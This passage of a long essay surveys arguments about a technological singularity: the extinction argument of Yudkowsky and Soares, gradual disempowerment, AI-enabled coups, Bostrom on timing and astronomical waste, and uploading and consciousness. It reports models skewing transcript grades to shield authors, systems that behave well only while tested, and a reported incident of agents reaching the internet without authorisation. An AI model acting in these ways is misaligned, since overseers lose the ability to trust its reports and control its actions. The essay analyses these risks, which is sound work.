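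Such an income would be easy to afford. If output grew tenfold, a tax of 6 percent would raise as much as all of today's wages. It is much less certain that the owners would agree to pay the tax once they no longer needed workers.

Some things would stay scarce however fast the economy grew. The economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods in 1976, because their value depends on having what others don't. If a thousand flats overlook a famous park and everyone's income rises tenfold, the price of the flats rises about tenfold and the same people live in them. Land is limited too, with only about 1.2 hectares of habitable land on Earth per person. So are rank and personal attention, since only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth of anything and an hour of a friend's attention still takes an hour of the friend's time.

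Machines could supply part of what people want from one another. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companions to offer the patience and affection that many people lack, which may matter a lot to someone lonely. People can invent new contests for status, so its scarcity is less of a problem than it seems. Amodei observes that hardly anyone is the best in the world at anything, and that most people don't seem to mind. Land is a harder problem because machines would compete with people for it.

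### The argument that everyone would die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. Their case comes down to six premises:

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read off from those numbers what it will try to do.
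2. Training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks produces one that pursues goals persistently.
3. Its goals will differ from the ones its developers intended. Evolution shaped humans to have children, and humans invented contraception.
4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, including what people need to live, and with nobody around to interfere.
5. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
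6. Developers can't learn by trial and error, because their first failure with a system that strong would be their last.

Few critics dispute the first premise, but several reviewers have complained that the others need more support. Clara Collier writes in *More Was Possible* that some of the book's examples don't quite make sense and that it doesn't fully explain some of its premises. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the argument completely abstract.

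Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects to the second premise because the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. Eray Özkural made a similar point a decade earlier in *Godseed* (2014), arguing that a machine could answer questions brilliantly without having any aim beyond a correct answer. That is probably true, but the premise only has to hold for the systems people build, and companies now build agents that work on their own for hours because customers pay for finished work.

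Changing Lanes has since reconsidered its argument because of an experiment by Anthropic in which models graded transcripts. When the instructions said a negative grade would lead to "punishment" for the transcript's author, about 74 percent of the grades were positive. When they said a positive grade would lead to punishment, only 3 percent were positive. The models seem to have skewed their grades to protect the author, which looks like a goal of their own. But it was a kind goal, so the result supports the second premise more than the third.

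Özkural's objection to the third premise is that greater intelligence helps an agent to learn about ethics. This is weak, because a good con artist understands his victims' feelings and still cheats them. A better objection is that developers train a system on human writing, test it thousands of times and correct what they dislike, none of which evolution could do. Older versions of the argument imagined them picking a mind at random from all possible minds. The reply is that tests only show how a system behaves while humans are still in control, and a system that recognises a test can behave well until it no longer has to. Much of the disagreement is about whether good behaviour in tests would continue after humans lost control, and nobody can yet settle that by looking inside the systems.

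Amodei rejects confident predictions like the one in the fourth premise. Olle Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* quotes Amodei's 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he says that people who don't build AI every day misjudge how easily "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong. Haggstrom replies that Amodei owes the public his concrete reasons for expecting this story to fail in humanity's favour. Haggstrom is right that surprises can be good or bad, but frequent surprises are still a reason to doubt anyone who claims near certainty.

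Transformer's *Book Review* objects more specifically to the same premise, arguing that humans keep monkeys around even though getting rid of them might serve human aims better. The comparison isn't very comforting, since about 60 percent of primate species are threatened with extinction, mostly because people want their forests. A machine economy could harm people in the same indifferent way, for instance by releasing so much waste heat that the Earth became too hot for them.

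The last two premises depend heavily on the speed of progress. Özkural thought that experiments and manufacturing would slow progress enough that no single laboratory or country could race ahead of the rest. If so, people could learn from the failures of weaker systems, and rival systems might restrain one another. Slower progress would give more warning, but developers would still eventually have to trust a system that could defeat them if they were wrong to trust it.

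Özkural also objected that a long chain of doubtful premises makes the conclusion improbable. Suppose the first premise is certain and the other five are independent. If each of the five has a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 59 percent. At 70 percent each, it is 17 percent. Neither figure is an estimate of the risk, because the premises aren't independent and a disaster could also happen in other ways. But moderate doubts about every premise are enough to defeat the claim of near certainty, while leaving a risk that would be unacceptable in commercial aviation.

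Stan describes a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorisation. The incident shows that developers' controls can fail and that capable agents can act outside their instructions in large numbers, but not that the agents wanted power or meant to harm anyone, or that a superintelligence would.

### Losing influence without an attack

Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever turned against them. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and so have to keep them alive and reasonably content. If AI did all of those jobs better, that dependence would end. Deliberate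 steering would also lose much of its force, because employers could, for example, quickly replace striking workers with AI.

People could gradually hand over control to AI systems without anyone wanting that outcome, because each step might look sensible at the time. A company that requires human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and a government will fear falling behind its rivals.

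People could get richer while their share of the economy shrank. Suppose humans receive all income today, and their income then grows by 20 percent a year while the whole economy doubles every year. After ten years, people would earn six times as much, but their share of the economy would have fallen to 0.6 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if machines compete for things that people need. If the price of land rose as fast as the economy grew, the average person's income would buy only 1/165 as much land as before.

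The closest precedent for states is a country funded by oil. Its government depends less on taxes, so it has less reason to listen to taxpayers, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. Norway is an exception because it was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969. This suggests strong institutions can survive such a change if they are in place before it. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, and a fully automated state would not need people for either.

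Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that an idea spread by AI systems could keep spreading after it had ruined its human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on these systems to keep each other in check would only move the problem. If the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, for instance, citizens who used to fund the state would depend on it for their income. This would give the state power over them just as it stopped needing them.

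Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that such scenarios treat technology as an almost unstoppable force and describe a society that slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. In his view, they include feedback that makes things worse but omit feedback that would slow the slide. People act on what they expect, as when panicking customers cause a run on a sound bank. The expectation of superintelligence could therefore set off mass movements and political conflict before superintelligence arrived, which he calls a "social singularity".

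The local opposition that has stopped American data centres is already some sign of this. But Kulveit's team does discuss resistance and explains why it might fail. If they are right about where human influence comes from, protest works best while the economy still needs the protesters, so it would have to come early. Jedlička's argument makes a smooth loss of human influence less likely, but it doesn't make the outcome safe, because a violent conflict over AI would itself be dangerous.

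### Power in a few human hands

AI could also remain perfectly obedient and serve very few people. Every ruler so far has needed other people to carry out orders, and those people could refuse. Suppose a coup needs 200 people, each with an independent 2 percent chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all 200 go along is less than 2 percent. If AI reduces the number needed to ten, that chance rises to 82 percent. After the coup, automated police and soldiers wouldn't refuse to fire on a crowd, and surveillance might stop the crowd from forming.

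Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI naturally favours democracy, and notes that it is likely to improve both propaganda and surveillance. He hopes it could also help dissidents by giving each one an adviser as skilled as the organisers who brought down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. This would work only if the government couldn't block the adviser, and a government with better AI would have a good chance of blocking it.

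His main proposal is for a coalition of democracies to take the lead in AI, secure the chip supply and share the benefits with countries that join. That might keep the most powerful systems away from dictators, but it would give the coalition's leaders enormous power. Forethought recommends spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies and keeping advanced AI available to many groups. Wide access is also risky, because the same systems might help a small group make a biological weapon. A reasonable compromise would spread control over AI widely while restricting its most dangerous abilities, although someone would have to enforce the restrictions.

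### The cost of going fast

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought imagine the last hundred years happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the start of the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

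MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology would speed up but people wouldn't. If everything sped up equally, people would think faster too, and nothing would really change. They compare the mismatch to living through the same century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. The American drug regulator has to give at least 15 days' notice of an advisory meeting, which would amount to five months of technological change at ten times the normal speed. At that speed, a law that takes two years to pass would take effect after 20 years' worth of change.

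AI advisers could help people decide faster, and might help more than any human adviser could. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this but reply that some problems would arrive before such advisers. Agreements to share power are also easier to reach while nobody knows who will end up with the most power. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that fast progress would be worse overall. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill says the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable.

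### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) uses this figure to argue that delaying superintelligence can also cause deaths. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeded, he assumes that everyone's risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, for a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone immediately. Building it raises life expectancy if

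(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 97 percent.

That startling figure comes mostly from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent. It also falls if people care less about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year and a constant yearly risk of death, the limit is

1 − (1/1,400 + 0.03)/(1/40 + 0.03) ≈ 44 percent

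Another option is to delay the technology. In the undiscounted model, a person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying during a one-year delay. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 percent, waiting that year is worthwhile only if safety research brings the risk below about 18 percent. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk is very high and safety research is slow. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

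Counting deaths instead of years of life strengthens the case for delay. A year's delay would lead to at most 62 million additional deaths, even if superintelligence would eventually have prevented every death. With 8.3 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk adds 83 million expected deaths. A year's delay would therefore save lives on average if it cut the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point.

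The interests of old and young people also conflict, which an average hides. With the same 3 percent discount rate, someone with 8 expected years left would gain from superintelligence at any risk below 80 percent, while someone with 70 years left would gain only if the risk were below 31 percent. Both would face the same risk, because nobody can launch a superintelligence for the old alone.

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk, and he doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of human extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life. Many people also care about what happens after they die, which Bostrom's calculation leaves out because it counts only people alive today. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replies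 that he wouldn't endorse that standpoint all things considered, and that he is examining one part of a complicated ethical question. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means that the 97 percent figure isn't a measure of how much risk a government should accept.

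## Whether a future of altered or replaced humans could be good

Bostrom's calculations compare lifespans for people who keep their bodies. A singularity could also turn people into software or replace them with machines. It would then be unclear whether the original people had survived, whether anyone was there to enjoy that future, and what would make it good.

### Whether an upload would be the same person

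In *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from his 2010 paper on the singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) asks whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. Showing that the upload would be conscious doesn't show that it would be the same person. If Dave had a twin identical to him in every molecule, the twin would be conscious in just the same way, but killing Dave would still end Dave's life.

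Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. On the biological view, a person lasts as long as their brain or living body does. On the psychological view, a person lasts as long as their memories, character and plans carry on, with each mental state helping to cause the next. On the closest-continuer view, a person lives on as whichever later being is most closely related to them. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is the psychological link, not being the same person, and that this link could connect one person now to two people later.

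If uploads are conscious, the four views give these results:

| View | A scan destroys the brain | Circuits replace neurons one by one | A scan leaves the brain intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Death | Death, at some unclear point | Survival in the old body only |
| Psychological | Survival | Survival | Two equally good candidates, who can't both be the same person |
| Closest continuer | Survival | Survival | Survival in the old body only |
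| Parfit | What matters continues | What matters continues | What matters continues twice |

The last case is the basis of Chalmers's argument for pessimism:

1. If a scan leaves Dave's brain intact, the upload isn't Dave.
2. If the upload isn't Dave when his brain survives, it isn't Dave when the scan destroys his brain.
3. So a destructive upload isn't Dave.

Closest-continuer theorists reject the second premise. But on their view, if a technician forgot to destroy the old brain, the upload wouldn't be Dave, even though the upload itself would be no different. Chalmers thinks an optimist does better to follow Parfit and say that Dave has what matters in both survivors. Parfit's view also has an awkward result. If the scan takes place on Monday and a doctor painlessly kills the original on Tuesday, this is about as bad as losing a day's memories, though the original would probably disagree.

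The argument for optimism starts with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month, for 100 months, with circuits that do exactly the same job.

1. No single replacement turns Dave into someone else.
2. If no single replacement does, all 100 together don't either.
3. So Dave survives the whole process.

A critic who rejects the first premise has to account for how small the steps can be, and may end up claiming that replacing one neuron can kill somebody. But similar step-by-step arguments can lead to implausible conclusions. Parfit imagined a surgeon who replaces a patient's memories and traits with Napoleon's, a few at a time. No single replacement seems fatal, yet the patient at the end is hardly the same person. Chalmers makes a stronger case by supposing that Dave stays awake throughout, with a single continuous stream of consciousness. He then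 shortens the process from years to hours to seconds, and asks why doing it all at once should be any different.

A pessimist can answer that identity depends on the stages in between. A ship can survive having all its planks replaced one by one, but a new ship built to the same plan is only a copy. Thomas Hobbes imagined someone saving the old planks and reassembling them into a second ship, and the same problem applies to brains. If the surgeons kept every removed neuron alive and put them back together, there would again be two candidates for Dave, and one would have all of his original brain. Gradual replacement may seem safer than copying partly because people don't imagine keeping the old parts.

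Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan. Other philosophers are more pessimistic. In the 2020 survey that Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, 54 percent said that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death, and 27.5 percent said it would be survival. Only 40 percent thought a teletransporter, which rebuilds a person from new matter, would be death. Doubt that software can be conscious probably explains much of the difference. (Only 23 percent of the philosophers invited completed the survey.)

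Parfit's view also applies to people who keep their bodies, because their psychological connection to their earlier selves weakens over time. If a random 1 percent of someone's memories and traits changed each year, about 37 percent of the original ones would remain after a century and about 0.004 percent after a thousand years. Someone who lived for 1,400 years might have almost nothing in common with the younger self who had hoped to live that long.

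### Whether software could be conscious

John Searle's "Chinese room" of 1980 is the best-known argument that running a program isn't enough for a mind. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering notes in Chinese. The answers are perfect, but the person understands none of them. The argument runs:

1. A program only manipulates symbols according to their form.
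2. A mind understands what its symbols mean.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their form isn't enough for understanding.
4. So running a program isn't enough for a mind.

The usual reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and the system as a whole might understand Chinese, just as a brain can even though no single neuron does. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 67 percent sided with Searle and 18 percent against him. An upload would copy the workings of a brain instead of following a rulebook, but Searle thought that simulating a brain would no more produce understanding than simulating a storm would make anyone wet.

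Chalmers answers that a simulated computer really is a computer, because being one depends only on how its parts work together. He thinks the same is true of consciousness, and argues for this by returning to Dave's gradual replacement. Dave's consciousness would have to vanish suddenly, fade or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny part would end a full mental life. If it faded, Dave might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours were as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both hard to believe, so he concludes that consciousness would stay.

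Searle imagined a worse possibility, in which the patient feels himself going blind and hears his own voice say that he can see perfectly well. Chalmers answers that the circuits do exactly what the neurons did, so nothing in the brain could be producing the patient's new, horrified thoughts. This answer is convincing against Searle's version, but it works less well against someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness, because the half-replaced Dave would then have fewer real beliefs instead of false ones.

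Recent work hasn't settled whether AI systems could be conscious. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and their colleagues checked AI systems for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. They found no strong candidates at the time and no obvious technical barrier to building one, but they assumed that the right computation is enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts this and argues that consciousness may depend on being alive.

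Under Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. An ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness, even while running a perfect emulation of a brain. Artificial neurons wired together like real ones might have plenty, so a person could survive the gradual replacement of their neurons but not being uploaded to an ordinary computer.

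If an upload failed to preserve consciousness, the failure would be very hard to detect. A perfect emulation of a person would report feeling fine whether or not it felt anything, so even a million such reports would be no evidence that the procedure worked. Chalmers predicts that most people will accept uploads as conscious once their friends and relatives have become partly artificial. He may well be right about what people will believe, but their belief wouldn't show that uploads are conscious, because their friends would behave the same way whether or not they were.

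If uploads weren't conscious, destructive uploading would be death on almost any view. A world in which everyone had uploaded might still produce science and music, but nobody would enjoy them.

### Life in a simulated world

Even conscious uploads might be missing something if their whole world were a simulation. Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), gives people any experiences they want, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. Meanwhile they float in a tank and believe that it is all really happening. Nozick's argument is:

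1. If only experiences mattered, we would have no reason to refuse the machine.
2. We do have a reason, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, and the machine only makes it feel as if we have.
3. So experiences aren't all that matters.

In the survey, 77 percent of philosophers would refuse the machine and 13 percent would enter it. Some of this reluctance may just be a preference for the life they already have. When Felipe De Brigard told students in a 2010 study that they were already in such a machine and could leave, nearly half chose to stay.

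A shared simulated world can avoid the isolation, deception and scripted events of Nozick's experience machine. Two uploads who become friends can help or disappoint each other, and a theorem proved in a simulation is still true. Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual worlds are real and that people can live meaningful lives in them. This seems right for relationships and most achievements, unless the friends are unconscious characters supplied by the software. However, someone who wants to climb a physical mountain can't do that in a simulation.

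Control of the hardware is a more serious problem. Whoever owned the computer could edit its inhabitants' memories, copy them without permission or delete them, which is more power than a landlord has over tenants.

### Machines as successors

Machines could also take over without anyone uploading. Moravec welcomed this prospect in his book *Mind Children* (1988), and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1994 that robots would inherit the Earth but would be our children. Their case is roughly:

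1. The most valuable thing about humans is what their minds can do, whatever their bodies are made of.
2. Machines could inherit this and take it much further.
3. Parents don't think it a tragedy when their children surpass and outlive them.
4. So it needn't be a tragedy if machines replace humanity.

The comparison with children is weaker than it looks, because children don't normally kill their parents and they leave room for other people's children. Children also start with human feelings, while machines would have only the feelings that developers managed to give them. If value depends on experience, the second premise also requires the machines to be conscious.

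Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a talk in 2023 called *AI Succession*. In a 2025 interview he set out four premises: nobody governs humanity as a whole, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings gain power over time. If all four are true, machines will probably take over eventually. But the premises don't show that this would be good, so Sutton's hope that people will welcome it needs a separate argument. The writer Daniel Faggella supplies part of that argument by requiring a "worthy successor" to be conscious, among other things.

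Other philosophers give reasons to regard humanity's end as a loss whatever comes next. Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would seem pointless to them if they knew that humanity would die out soon after they did. Machine successors might carry on some of those projects, though they wouldn't need the cure. G. A. Cohen defended a more general principle about existing things, which can be applied to humanity:

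1. If something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep it that doesn't depend only on how much value it contains.
2. Humanity is valuable.
3. So something is lost if humanity ends, even if its replacement contains more value.

The first premise fits how people treat what they love, since no decent parent would swap a child for a happier one. It leaves open how large the loss would be, so a defender of machine successors could accept the premise and still think replacing humans worthwhile. It also gives no reason to oppose machines that live alongside humans.

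### Enhancement and a world without need for effort

Francis Fukuyama objects even to changes that leave humans in charge. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that equal rights rest on a shared human essence, which he calls "Factor X". If biotechnology changed that essence in some people but not others, the basis for equal rights would disappear. He also thinks good and bad traits depend on each other, so people who never felt jealousy might never feel love.

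Shared nature offers less protection than the first argument requires, because slaves had the same nature as their owners and it did not protect them. Rights could rest instead on the ability to suffer and make plans, which enhanced people would still have. But Fukuyama is right to worry about equality. Democracies have never had voters who could copy themselves. A person with enough computers could make a million copies in an afternoon, and each copy would have a reasonable claim to a vote.

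In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do all day if everything went well. He calls this condition "post-instrumental", meaning that nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs, and people need a culture that teaches them to enjoy leisure. Under deep redundancy, even self-improvement is pointless, because tiny robots can exercise a sleeping body and AI can edit new skills directly into a brain.

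Bostrom is still optimistic. He thinks intense pleasure and beauty could make up for some loss of meaning, and that AI could give people "artificial purpose" by setting them challenges. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which a fully redundant person couldn't do. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton finds this plausible but incomplete, because Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure against meaning or defends his theory against its rivals.

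Deep redundancy may also be less complete than it sounds, because some purposes depend on who does something, and a machine can't take those over by doing it better. Someone who wants to win a chess game themselves can't have a stronger AI win it for them, and a daughter who wants her father at her wedding wouldn't accept a better guest in his place. These purposes might not be enough for people who want the world to need them.

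### Counting people who might exist

All these views concern what a life would be like. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asks how many lives there could be. He assumes that the local supercluster of galaxies has 10¹³ stars, that each could power 10⁴² operations a second, and that a simulated person needs 10¹⁷. Dividing gives

10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

people alive at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. With ten billion biological humans around each star instead, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

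The figure of 10⁴² operations a second for each star is easier to defend than it looks. At the Sun's output, it requires 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. That is about 260 times what today's chips achieve, if one operation counts as one FLOP, and not far above the 200-fold gain that Epoch AI thinks current technology could reach. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, but correcting for this lowers the total by only about a factor of ten.

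Bostrom concludes from these numbers that anyone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speeding up progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculates that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

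The expansion of the universe leads to a similar answer. A ship leaving now at nearly the speed of light could reach galaxies up to about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of delay brings that limit about one light year closer, so the reachable volume shrinks by about 3/(16.5 billion), or one part in 5.5 billion. Losing 1 percent of it would take roughly 55 million years. People who cite "astronomical waste" today usually mean the loss from never expanding, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes, although Bostrom's title refers to the loss from delay.

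The comparison between safety and delay works only if the future is finite, and Bostrom sets infinite cases aside. With a cosmological constant, Krauss and Starkman's limit of about 10¹²⁰ bits would allow at most 4 × 10⁹³ simulated lives of a century each, if every operation erased one bit. If dark energy fades and thought can continue forever, the total could be infinite. One percent of an infinite total is as large as the whole, so comparing totals no longer helps decide whether safety is worth a delay.

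A more basic objection is that nobody loses anything by never existing:

1. An outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone.
2. People who never exist are not worse off than they would otherwise have been.
3. So their absence doesn't make the outcome worse.

Bostrom considers a version of this view that counts mainly the interests of existing people. If none of them could live to see the stars settled, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. If some might live that long, they would have a huge amount to gain, so speed would matter as well as safety. He takes this standpoint in his 2026 paper on timing.

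Taken strictly, the objection also implies that creating someone whose whole life would be agony doesn't wrong that person. Most people reject this, but then they have to explain why future suffering counts and future happiness doesn't. On the total view, 10³⁸ lives that are barely worth living are better than ten billion wonderful ones, provided their total wellbeing is larger. Neither view is reliable enough to decide what happens to everyone alive.

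### What it would cost to keep bodies

Bodies look very wasteful in Bostrom's estimates, which give 10³⁸ uploads but only 10²³ people with bodies, mostly because the uploads use each star's entire energy output while the people use about one planet's worth. The four rocky planets of the solar system have a total mass of 1.2 × 10²⁵ kilograms. If engineers turned it all into space habitats at 100 tonnes per person, about 10²⁰ people could live around the Sun. Uploads would then outnumber people with bodies by 100,000 to one, instead of 10¹⁵ to one.

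That is still enough to favor uploads for someone who counts only total wellbeing. Even if there were just a 1 in 1,000 chance that uploads are conscious, their expected total wellbeing would be 100 times greater. Someone deciding whether to upload themselves has more reason to be cautious. Among philosophers who took a side, 34 percent thought a person would survive uploading. If that were the true chance, life as an upload would have to be worth about three times as much as life in a body to justify the risk.

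A longer life may not be a good enough reason to risk uploading. Bostrom bases his figure of 1,400 years on rejuvenation medicine, which would keep the body, though he notes that uploads with backup copies could live much longer. Someone who keeps their body can also decide to upload later, while a destructive scan can't be undone. The case for keeping the body is strongest for people who hold the biological view of identity, think that only living things can be conscious, or share Fukuyama's attachment to human nature.

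People who disagree about this could make different choices. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so uploads could leave the whole planet to people with bodies and still have almost all of that light. A strict total utilitarian would still object, because on Bostrom's figures the sunlight that reaches the Earth could run more than 4 × 10¹⁵ uploads.
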